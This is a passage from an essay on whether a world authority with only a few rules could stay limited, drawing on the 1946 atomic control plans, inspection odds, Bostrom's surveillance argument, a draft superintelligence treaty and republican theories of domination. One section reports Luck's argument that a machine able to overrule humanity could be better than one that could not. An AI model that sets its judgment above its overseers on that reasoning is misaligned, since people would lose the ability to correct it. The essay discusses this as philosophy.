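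This is a fair answer to the charge of American domination, but it only partly resolves the difficulty. Gorbachev was liberalising his own country at the time, and no leader of Russia or China has since gone as far. Some of Deudney's rules would also be much harder for an autocracy to accept than for a democracy. He wants open laboratories, shared control over the use of nuclear weapons and courts that can try heads of state. A ruler whose position depends on secrecy and personal command might see these as an attempt to change his regime, even if no American helped run the union.

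Craig's own solution has a worse version of the same problem. He thinks the great powers must compromise and create a world state that takes all nuclear weapons, because otherwise none of them could be sure that the rest had disarmed. But who ran that state would matter far more than who ran Deudney's union. A government that refuses to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories is unlikely to surrender its whole arsenal to a body that its rivals might dominate. Craig accepts that tyranny is a serious danger and says people should look for ways to prevent it, but he proposes none in the article.

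Inoguchi had already complained in 2008 that *Bounding Power* did not explain how the world could reach such an order without much violence or hierarchy along the way. Deudney once hoped that a nuclear attack would shock governments into acting sensibly. By 2016 he was less confident and thought it might start a new arms race instead. In his 2024 chapter, he suggests that countries without nuclear weapons could begin the teaching and the oaths among themselves, then press the nuclear powers to join. More than seventy countries have joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has.

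## How much power does it take to enforce only a few rules?

Deudney thinks states could give up nuclear weapons without creating a general enforcer, and Craig thinks they could not. Their disagreement matters for any minimal authority, because even a short rule may take enormous power to enforce. Whoever enforces a ban on states holding nuclear weapons, for example, must inspect factories and military bases, track the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, find undeclared sites, and overpower any state that refuses to disarm.

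In 1946 American officials worked out in some detail what enforcing only a few rules would involve. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and the new United Nations had set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating them.

### An agency that owns the uranium

The State Department gave the problem to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group. It describes how the consultants first tried to design a system of inspection and then gave up on it as the main safeguard.

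Inspection would be hard because a country producing atomic power does mostly the same things as one producing bombs. If nations ran their own plants and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job, and expected the host countries to resent the inspections. A nation that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to cheat first.

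They proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous part of the industry. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence. For example, they could run research reactors on fuel that the Authority leased to them after making it hard to use in a bomb.

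Ownership would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anybody else's uranium mine breaks the rule, whatever its owner intends to do with the ore. The Authority's engineers would also learn a lot about a country's nuclear work by running plants there. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might ask a body such as the International Court to request access.

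The consultants wanted the Authority to do no more than security required, but enforcing one rule about weapons would still have given it a large part in energy policy. It would have been one of the largest industrial enterprises in the world. The consultants expected its plants to produce about half of all atomic power, so it would have had to decide where to sell electricity, which mines to leave idle and how to pay countries for their ore.

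It would also have had to stay ahead in research, because inspectors can't look for a kind of factory they have never heard of. For example, the consultants predicted that nobody would be able to release large amounts of energy by fusing light nuclei in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

The Authority would have owned a great deal of property but had no army. The consultants wanted its plants and stockpiles spread among nations, so that a country that seized those on its own soil would gain no great lead over the others. Here they relied on something like the mutual restraint that Deudney favours.

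### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch thought it needed penalties. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept most of the Authority's powers but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as holding a bomb, separating material for one or seizing one of the Authority's plants. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Baruch defended the lack of a veto by arguing that time would be short, since a nation that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

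Baruch left open what force would punish a great power. That August his delegation discussed the question with its military advisers, and the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) record wide disagreement. General George Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stock of bombs in trust for the United Nations. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's aides, doubted that other countries would accept this and thought that either a United Nations force should hold the bombs or nobody should. General Lyman Lemnitzer worried that if the international body had no bombs, a nation would gain more by building some. Another aide observed that as long as bombs existed anywhere, an attack would come with very little warning. General Charles Cabell suggested distributing bomb parts among several powers so that none could use them alone, but others objected that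 a great power might veto their use and that assembly would take too long.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff raised another difficulty in *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* (1946). The United Nations has no territory of its own, so any stock of bombs would have to be kept in some country, where an unscrupulous power might capture it. If several countries shared the stock, each would have a surprise weapon ready to use.

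Baruch also saw that a state would not give up a winning weapon in return for protection against that weapon alone. It would want a guarantee against germ warfare, gas and perhaps war itself. This is a serious problem for an authority with a single rule, because a nuclear power with a stronger neighbour may keep its bombs mainly to deter an ordinary invasion. To persuade such a state to disarm, the authority would have to promise to defend it, and would need an army to keep the promise. Baruch's military advisers nevertheless wanted to leave other weapons for later. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought that including them would make the problem hopelessly complicated.

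### Why both sides refused

The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. The Americans offered to stop making bombs and dispose of their existing ones once a system of control was working, and Groves reckoned that reaching that stage would take at least five years. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the ban first. According to *Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology American officials later drew up, his plan would have destroyed existing bombs within three months and kept the veto. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union was building a bomb of its own, and Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check for such work.

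The American offer also committed the United States to less than it seemed to. At the August meeting, Admiral Richmond Turner reminded his colleagues that the United States had not promised to destroy its bombs, only to dispose of them as a future treaty required. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief military aide, had written to Baruch that the country should accept no limit on production until inspectors had tested their methods and found them effective. He also wanted a majority of the Security Council to be able to authorise atomic retaliation.

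*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that its plan would in time remove nearly every advantage the United States had in atomic energy. Craig thinks that Soviet spying, which became public in February 1946, made this risk intolerable to Truman. Stalin also had reason for alarm. He knew that the Americans knew about his bomb project, so accepting a plan without a veto would have exposed his country to punishment from the start.

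A fairer plan might have failed too. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. At the end of 1946 the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and one other member abstaining. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result a tribute to the proposals' fairness. But a ban on national bombs could not work without the Soviet Union. Gromyko told the Security Council in 1947 that powers as broad as the Authority's were incompatible with the sovereignty of states, a reasonable objection given how much the Authority would have owned. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in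 1949.

### Is 99 per cent enough?

In January 1946, before either American plan existed, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that in a world of sovereign states "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". They compared atomic control with the control of narcotics, in which countries police themselves under international supervision. That system worked fairly well, yet anyone willing to pay could still buy drugs. The Joint Chiefs thought the world could not tolerate a similar leakage of atomic bombs. The only lasting remedy they could see was a world state to which nations gave up enough sovereignty to secure the rule of law, though this seemed unattainable.

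Small chances of failure add up quickly when inspectors must find many sites. Suppose a country has 50 hidden sites, and inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 50 is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent, so the chance that they miss at least one is about 39 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, they would need a 99.98 per cent chance of finding each site. Real searches are less independent than this, because one defector might reveal all the sites or one good method of concealment might hide them all.

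How much this matters depends on what a violator can do with the sites that inspectors miss. If each site held one bomb, and a country needed at least five to gain anything, its chance of keeping that many would be about 1 in 7,000. Baruch presumed that no nation would start a war with a single bomb, but a government with one bomb in a disarmed world could threaten to destroy a city, and nobody else would know whether it had more.

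Building new bombs in secret is harder than hiding old ones, because one discovery can expose the whole programme. Suppose a country needs five facilities, from the mine to the bomb factory, and inspectors have only an even chance of finding each. All five would then stay hidden about 3 per cent of the time. Barnard and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody could conceal such a large effort. Groves was less confident and told the August meeting that it would not be hard to hide any of the American enrichment processes inside a large industrial plant.

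Changes in technology have since strengthened Groves's case. A modern centrifuge plant is much smaller than the wartime American plants and uses far less electricity. Iran built one under a mountain near Qom, and Western governments exposed it in 2009, before it began operating. Finding it took national intelligence services as well as inspectors.

As Craig recounts, Hans Morgenthau, a leading American realist, told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective overall disarmament "is tantamount to the establishment of a world government". Morgenthau thought that no state would disarm unless a power above them all could find and stop cheats, because every state knows that any other might keep some weapons back. He also thought that the rival powers had to settle their political quarrels before they could disarm, and he saw little prospect of that. Craig bases his case for a world state on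 the same argument, and adds that a world authority without a monopoly over the means of waging war would eventually face a nuclear power that it could not coerce.

An authority with that monopoly would be a world state even if it had only one rule. But Craig's argument assumes that states will not disarm unless they are nearly certain that everyone else will too. That was true of the United States in 1946, but other states have disarmed with much less assurance. South Africa dismantled its six bombs while the great powers kept theirs. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory in the 1990s. In return, Russia and other states gave Ukraine assurances about its borders, but Russia has since invaded it twice. A state in Ukraine's position would probably now ask for something closer to the guarantee Baruch described.

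### Inspectors without an army

Two existing bodies with modest powers enforce rules against chemical and nuclear weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states, a few hundred staff and no troops. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical stockpiles its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. It can report violations to its members and the Security Council, but it can't punish anyone.

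Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret bomb programme, part of which was at a complex they visited. The world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War, and many countries then agreed to let inspectors see more. The inspectors did better in North Korea in 1992, when they found that their samples did not match the government's account of its plutonium, but nobody stopped North Korea from building a bomb.

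A weak inspectorate can uphold a rule if the rest of the world can survive an occasional breach. Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 under threat of an American attack and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. The ban survived because the sarin attack did not put other members at Syria's mercy, as a secret stock of nuclear bombs might have done.

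The forces an authority must keep ready also depend on how much warning it gets before a violation becomes dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the plutonium has already been separated from spent fuel, because a state could soon turn it into a weapon. For uranium that still needs a lot of enrichment, the goal is a year. When a violation takes a long time to become dangerous, other states can negotiate, impose sanctions or raise an army after they discover it. An authority that expects only a few days' warning must have its forces ready beforehand.

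These inspectorates don't show that a weak authority could abolish nuclear weapons. The present system lets some states keep large arsenals, and these give other states some protection if a new country cheats. In a world without those arsenals, a hidden bomb would give its owner a much greater advantage. The inspectors also depend on strong states they do not control, whose actions can make inspection harder. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

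### When anyone could break the rule

Nuclear weapons are hard to make, so a treaty can concentrate on a small number of governments, mines and factories. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Nobody could guard all the world's glass, and a ban on these weapons would have to hold for billions of people.

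Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use a weapon that could destroy a city and would not be deterred by punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. If the police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 could still destroy a city each. He concludes that states would have to watch everybody closely enough to stop attacks while they are being prepared.

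He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that if the cost fell to $140 per person a year, the world could watch everyone for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. That would still be over a trillion dollars a year, and the $140 is an assumption about future prices, not the cost of an actual design. Mistakes would be a problem too. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would flag eight million innocent people, or about a thousand for every real attacker.

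Bostrom says that if one person could start a plague that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. A world authority would therefore have to make every state take part in the monitoring. Even if its only rule were a ban on such attacks, it would need to be sure that somebody was watching inside every home on Earth.

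Few dangers would require near-total surveillance. Bostrom considers a world in which the climate is far more sensitive to emissions than it is in ours. Governments there could punish polluters afterwards and let a few escape, because the damage builds up slowly. If the danger is that states have a strong reason to strike first, watching private citizens does little good. An authority could instead order states to dismantle their weapons and send inspectors to check, perhaps keeping an arsenal of its own. Bostrom thinks near-total surveillance may be necessary when individuals can cause a catastrophe quickly, with materials too common to restrict.

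Bostrom leaves open whether such a dangerous invention is possible, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure that it is not, and he does not say that the world should build the Panopticon. He mostly sets aside the case against surveillance, but warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try a better system. He suggests starting with narrower measures. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. The consultants of 1946 had the same idea about uranium. An authority that controls a scarce thing every violator needs can avoid watching everybody, but only while that thing remains scarce and necessary.

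### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation, published a draft treaty to stop the race to build superintelligent machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on the scarcity of advanced computer chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI's GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2023. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10^22. Owners of more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, a powerful chip made by Nvidia, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Members could act against a violator and, as a last resort, destroy its hardware.

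The treaty's drafters believe that a single breach could lead to human extinction, so they have even more reason than the Joint Chiefs to find 99 per cent inadequate. Large violations would be fairly hard to hide, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips and big data centres use a lot of electricity. Small violations would be much easier to hide, because sixteen of these chips fit in a single cabinet, and a government or company could scatter many cabinets among ordinary offices. Nobody knows how much time there would be between a successful training run and a machine that nobody could stop.

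The authority would also need more power as training methods improved. Suppose that each year researchers found ways to get the same result with a third of the previous year's computation. After four years, a permitted run of 10^24 operations would achieve what once took about 8 × 10^25. The authority would have to keep lowering its limits, which would bring smaller and smaller computers under inspection, or stop the research that made training more efficient.

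The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Inspectors can count chips, but a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics that one person can work out at home. To enforce the research restrictions, inspectors would have to know what AI researchers were working on. Barnard and colleagues hoped to do without similar inspectors, who would have had to keep track of physicists and their students.

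## Which objections apply even to an authority that rarely acts?

An authority that could find a hidden bomb and disarm the state that built it could also do many other things. Suppose that for a century it only enforces a ban on war and on a few weapons. Walzer's religious communities would have little to complain of, and most of Rawls's peoples would have little reason to rebel. Some philosophers would still say that nobody on Earth was free, because the authority could interfere with anyone if it chose to.

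### A kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop this idea, which he takes from the republican tradition. He thinks people are free only if nobody could stop them at will from doing what they want, whereas many people think it is enough that nobody does. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) quotes his definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to respect the interests of those affected, as they judge them. The stronger party can therefore dominate without ever interfering, just as a rider who lets the reins hang can still pick them up whenever he likes.

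Sparrow argues that a superintelligent machine that wished humans well would still have power over them, and concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". The same reasoning applies to a government with the only army in the world. If it let Peru run its own schools, Peru would do so only with permission that the government could withdraw.

Power can affect people's behaviour even when its owner seldom uses it. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union left Finland its parliament, courts and market economy, but Finnish politicians and editors took care not to offend Moscow. In 1974 a Finnish publisher turned down Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, and the Finnish translation came out in Sweden. Sparrow expects that people living under a friendly machine would likewise try to please it, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react.

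In Pettit's view, laws interfere with people but do not dominate them if the government has to track their interests and they can effectively contest its decisions. The objection to a minimal authority then becomes a question about what could force a supreme power to meet these conditions.

National governments show that force is not always necessary to restrain a powerful leader. In 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over tapes that were likely to end his presidency. Nixon was commander-in-chief and the court had no soldiers, yet he obeyed. Congress could have removed him if he had refused, and he could not count on officials to keep taking his orders. The American state could overwhelm any citizen, but no one person could direct that power as he pleased. A world authority might work the same way if its commanders, judges and legislators depended on different people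 for their jobs.

Sparrow thinks citizens also need the ability to overthrow their government as a last resort. By definition, nobody has that ability against a singleton. Sparrow's standard seems too strict to me. A majority that could overthrow a tyrant could also oppress a minority, so by this test hardly anyone in any country is free of domination. But a world authority does have a real weakness here, because its subjects would have nothing to fall back on if its courts and elections failed.

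The courts and elections that control an authority might also decay if it rarely acts. People learn whether a government obeys its courts by suing it, and they learn to use elections by caring who wins. If the authority did almost nothing for a century, few people would challenge it or follow its affairs, so the decay might go unnoticed until the controls were needed.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that domination may be acceptable if the dominator would interfere only for the right reasons. If being dominated by a benevolent power were always bad, he argues, we should also hope that God does not exist. He imagines a future in which humanity grows decadent and fearful and sets out to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy, and argues that a machine that could overrule us would then be better than one that could not. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus,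 who argues that parents cannot give children adequate care and intimacy without some power to dominate them.

Luck is right that domination is one harm to weigh against others. A weak country that lives in fear of a nuclear-armed neighbour is hardly free either, and it might reasonably prefer a distant authority with few rules. But the argument helps only if we know that the dominator is good, and Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly machine would be. Parents are also a poor model for a world authority, because courts can take children away from cruel parents and children eventually grow up.

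Pettit has not used the argument to condemn a world state on principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2010 he proposed a "republican law of peoples" under which each people would have a non-dominating government and be free from domination by outside powers. He rejected a world state built like a domestic republic as infeasible. He worried more about powerful states than about international agencies, and suggested that weak states form blocs to resist the strong. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, he later allowed that a world state, or a world without states, might better satisfy the republican ideal, but he did not pursue either possibility.

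The republican political theorist Cécile Laborde argues that strong states also dominate weak ones through unfair rules in areas such as trade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catherine Lu suggests that, under globalisation, only a world state may be able to give every state effective self-determination. Such a world state would have to regulate trade and finance. A minimal authority would end the threat of invasion but leave domination through unfair rules in place.

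### Leaving a country and leaving the authority

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University who favours something close to open borders, opposes world government because he fears a government that nobody could emigrate from. This differs from the usual nationalist objection, which is that world government threatens a country's independence. Somin makes the argument in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) and later revised it for the Cato Institute.

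Somin thinks "voting with your feet" is in crucial respects better than voting in elections. A single vote almost never decides an election, so it is rational for most people to learn little about politics. People who choose where to live get what they choose, so they have a reason to learn about it first. Governments that want to attract workers and businesses also have to compete for them. Somin illustrates how this competition could be lost with a plan, endorsed by 140 governments, for a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational companies. Many of those governments are unlikely to pass the necessary laws, he says, but a world government could probably impose the tax on everyone.

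The example concerns a government that sets taxes. An authority that dealt only with war and weapons would leave about two hundred countries with different taxes, schools and laws, and people could move between them as far as those countries allowed. Somin concedes that a world state might make migration easier by removing national barriers, though he notes that many governments restrict movement within their own borders.

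A minimal authority can therefore let people leave any society on Earth, but not the authority itself. Better drafting couldn't fix this, because a state that could withdraw could rearm. If everyone's safety depends on nobody having a certain weapon, the ban has to apply everywhere people might go.

Being unable to leave a world authority's jurisdiction would matter little to people while the authority kept to its rules, since few of them would want to move somewhere that allowed biological weapons. But people also value being able to leave in case their government later turns on them. Many Jews who left Germany in 1933 had lived there contentedly in 1928. If a world authority began to persecute some of its subjects, they would have nowhere to go, even if it had been restrained until then.

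Somin illustrates the danger with a world democracy that has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. He puts the chance that it becomes one within a century at 37 per cent, but that is roughly the chance that it remains a democracy (0.99 to the power of 100). The chance that it becomes a dictatorship is about 63 per cent, so his mistake understates his own case. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, though Somin thinks the true figure could be higher because most of the world's people have little experience of democracy.

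He also points out that nobody could deter an authority with a monopoly of nuclear weapons, and that it might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others. A tyrant might prefer to use police and ordinary troops, because they would leave the city able to pay taxes. But the rebels would know that the tyrant had the bombs, and that could be enough to make them surrender. Deudney's union would largely avoid the problem, because it would have no central arsenal.

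### No help from outside

The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat," in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), makes the best-known case that a bad world government might never end. Caplan calls governments totalitarian if, like Stalin's and Mao's, they tried to remake human nature by terror and by controlling the economy and the news. He asks whether such governments were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky that they did not last.

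Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao ended mostly by luck. Hitler had no serious opposition at home and fell only because foreign armies defeated him. Stalin and Mao ruled securely until they died, even while millions of their subjects starved. Their systems softened because later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. These leaders and their colleagues could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. In 1989, for example, Boris Yeltsin visited a supermarket near Houston and was shaken by how much it had to sell. Two years later he was president of Russia and helped to dissolve the Soviet Union.

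A totalitarian government can try to keep its future leaders loyal by cutting them off from the world, as North Korea has done. But an isolated country learns little from others and falls behind them, until a foreign power can remove its rulers at little risk. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely because nobody would overtake it, and its officials would have no better society to compare with their own. Caplan adds that new technology might help such a government keep sceptics out of power, for instance by scanning the brains of candidates for office, or might keep one leader alive indefinitely.

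In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his estimate that there is a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. This figure allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms. If one had a one in four chance of forming in that time, the estimate would imply a 20 per cent chance that it would become totalitarian and last. Caplan calls the number guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. But he thinks that people who want to unite the world against other catastrophes should consider whether uniting it is the greater threat.

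Caplan admits that the historical evidence is thin, and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. It is also unclear how far his argument applies to an authority that starts with only a few rules. Such an authority would have to take over many functioning countries before it resembled a totalitarian government, which controls nearly everything. Until then, its officials would be surrounded by other ways of life. These countries could set an example, but if the authority had already disarmed them, they could not defeat it as the Allies defeated Hitler.

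In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might be the best protection against a totalitarian one, because it could stop anybody else from conquering the world. Caplan answered that nobody was likely to do so anyway, because modern communications would prevent any country from keeping a decisive invention to itself for long enough. If he is wrong, refusing to create a world authority might only mean that a worse one is established first.

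### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom described a more general form of the problem three years before Caplan's chapter appeared. When one state goes bad, the existence of others can limit the damage. Other states may outcompete it, invade it or intervene. Its people may emigrate, foreign science and technology may reach those who stay, and more successful societies may inspire them to reform or revolt. None of this would happen if a singleton went bad, because there would be no other states.

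Suppose that free governments have a 1 per cent chance of becoming despotic each year, and that despotic governments have a 5 per cent chance of becoming free again. Over the long run, about one government in six will be despotic at any given time. Now suppose that the world has only one government and that, without outside pressure, its yearly chance of recovery is 0.1 per cent. In the long run it will be despotic about 91 per cent of the time. To bring that down to one-sixth, its founders would have to make it fifty times less likely to become despotic. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a world government must be much less likely than a national one to become despotic if it is to be equally free over time. Having few rules might reduce that risk, but it would not help the government recover.

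Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it. This would help correct honest mistakes. In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world, but few in the United States, where an official named Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it. If one agency had decided for every country, there might have been no one in her position to refuse.

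A minimal authority would preserve this kind of variety in everything it left alone, but not in the few matters it governed. A ban on a dangerous line of biological research, for example, has to apply everywhere, so if that research would have led to a vaccine, no country could find out. Nor could the inner societies protect themselves if the authority turned malicious, since they would exist only as long as it tolerated them.

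### Tyrants at home

The victims of a national government might instead object that a minimal authority would do too little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dante wrote that his emperor would hold kings "contentedly within the borders of their kingdoms". Confining a cruel king to his kingdom would not protect his subjects. The same article quotes the philosopher Charles Jones, who observes that sovereign states often violate the rights of their own citizens. An authority that only kept the peace between states would not help these citizens.

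An authority that only prevented war might even make things worse for people living under tyrants. In January 1979 a Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia overthrew the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people. A few months later Tanzanian troops drove the dictator Idi Amin out of Uganda. Both dictatorships had attacked their neighbours, who fought back mainly for their own reasons. An effective ban on war would have prevented the Khmer Rouge's attacks on Vietnam, but also the invasion that overthrew them. The United Nations Charter already forbids most invasions, but nobody enforces it reliably, and tyrants would be safer if somebody did.

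Some plans for peace have gone further and protected rulers from their own people. Saint-Pierre's league would have helped its members suppress rebellions. Rousseau objected that it could not protect princes from revolt without also protecting their subjects from tyranny. After Napoleon's defeat, Austria, Prussia and Russia treated revolution as a threat to the peace of Europe. In 1821, with the approval of the other two, Austria sent an army to Naples to restore the king's absolute rule.

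A minimal authority could promise to stay out of rebellions, but if its rules forbade outsiders from arming rebels, the government would have the advantage because it would already have police. If the authority tried to stop both sides from fighting, it would have to decide who should govern the country.

Disarmament would help subjects in one way, because a ruler without tanks, aircraft or poison gas is easier to resist. In 1988 Iraqi forces killed about 5,000 Kurds with chemical weapons in Halabja. An authority that had removed those weapons would have saved many of the victims without asking how Iraq was governed.

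Local tyrants would also still face most of the pressures on Bostrom's list. Their subjects could flee, if other countries would take them, and could learn from freer societies, while the tyrants' economies fell behind. Of these pressures, the authority would rule out only invasion, but in the worst cases invasion may be the only thing that works quickly enough. The authority could make an exception for mass murder, but it would then need to judge what governments do to their own people, which is the power Falk feared strong states would misuse.

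### What each objection depends on

In the table, "yes" means that limiting an authority in this respect would greatly weaken the objection. A dash means it would make little difference, and a question mark means the answer is doubtful.

| Objection | Scope | Structure | Capacity | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws weaken over a large territory (Kant) | ? | ? | – | – |
| Government becomes paternal (Kant) | yes | – | – | – |
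| Rulers without rivals need not be moderate (Kant) | – | ? | yes | – |
| Peoples rebel against central rule (Rawls) | yes | – | ? | yes |
| Factions fight over the centre (Waltz) | ? | yes | yes | – |
| Cultures cannot stay separate (Walzer) | yes | yes | – | – |
| Nobody has a country to defend (Burns) | – | – | – | – |
| Officials police private disrespect (Burns) | yes | – | – | – |
| The centre decides the limits of its own power (Cocks) | – | yes | – | – |
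| Voters are too many or know too little (Cocks, Somin) | ? | ? | – | – |
| Strong states misuse the power to intervene (Falk) | yes | yes | – | – |
| Citizens will not treat foreigners as equals (Mukherjee) | yes | – | – | – |
| One great power runs the authority (Craig) | – | yes | yes | – |
| Enforcement requires watching everyone (Bostrom) | ? | – | yes | – |
| Everyone lives at the authority's mercy (Pettit, Sparrow) | – | ? | yes | yes |
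| Nobody can leave the authority (Somin) | ? | – | – | yes |
| Nobody can deter the authority (Somin) | – | yes | yes | – |
| Nothing outside can correct it (Caplan, Bostrom) | ? | ? | yes | yes |
| Local tyrants are safer | worse | – | yes | – |

Kant's worry about large territories and Cocks's about huge electorates concern size, which is not one of the four. A shorter list of laws or a federal structure would help a little with both.

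Armed member states might restrain a world authority as foreign rivals restrain a state, though they might also fight each other. If the authority were not permanent, Rawls's peoples could leave peacefully and would not need to rebel. His entry for capacity is doubtful because some peoples might accept a strong authority if it let them keep their own armies. In Waltz's case, giving the authority only a few rules to enforce would reduce only the lawful powers a faction would win by taking control of it. The amount of surveillance needed depends more on the kind of rules than on their number.

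Whether an authority's structure can prevent domination depends on how strict the test is. Independent courts and a divided command might meet Pettit's requirement of effective challenge, but Sparrow's test requires that people be able to overthrow the authority. It is unclear whether limiting the authority's scope answers Somin's objection about leaving, because narrow rules give people less to flee from today but no refuge if the rules change. Limiting scope might help answer Caplan's and Bostrom's objections, because an authority that leaves most matters alone also leaves more societies to learn from. Structure might help too, but those societies could correct the central authority only if they kept some power over it.

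Burns's objection about having a country to defend has no entry because it applies to any arrangement that abolishes war. The objection about local tyrants is the only one that grows stronger as the authority's scope shrinks. Making the authority weaker would reduce the problem, but only because neighbouring states could then go to war.

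## Do authorities with limited mandates stay limited?

Limiting a world authority's scope would answer several classical objections, but only as long as the limits held. Nobody has created a world authority with a short list of rules and the force to uphold them, so the evidence has to come from institutions that partly resemble one. The United States began with a central government limited to listed powers, and the European Union began as a community for coal and steel. The UN Security Council has the mandate closest to a minimal world authority's, since its main job is to keep the peace between states.

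### From "few and defined" powers to homegrown wheat

In *Federalist* 45, published in January 1788, Madison assured New Yorkers that the new federal government's powers would be "few and defined", while those left to the states would be "numerous and indefinite". He expected the federal government to deal mostly with war, diplomacy and foreign trade.

Brutus, a pseudonymous opponent of the Constitution, had predicted the opposite three months earlier in *Brutus I*, published in a New York newspaper. He thought Congress's power to make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers could justify almost any law. He also thought that every body of men with power tries to get more, and that federal politicians would come to see the states as an obstacle. A later Anti-Federalist essay, reprinted by the University of Chicago Press, added that federal judges would favour the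 central government, partly because the Constitution describes that government's most important powers in general terms.

The first major test came in the Supreme Court case *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Congress had chartered a national bank, which the Constitution does not mention, and Maryland had taxed it. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it. But he read "necessary" in the Necessary and Proper Clause as "appropriate", which gave Congress implied powers to use any suitable means the Constitution did not forbid. A doctrine like this is hard to avoid, because nobody can list in advance all the means a task will require, but under it a short list of powers may permit a great deal.

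Congress rarely used this freedom to regulate business until 1887, and for fifty years after that the justices often resisted. They held that Congress could regulate trade between states but not manufacturing or mining. In 1935 they struck down federal rules on wages and hours, warning that otherwise there would be "virtually no limit to the federal power". Two years later they began to uphold similar laws.

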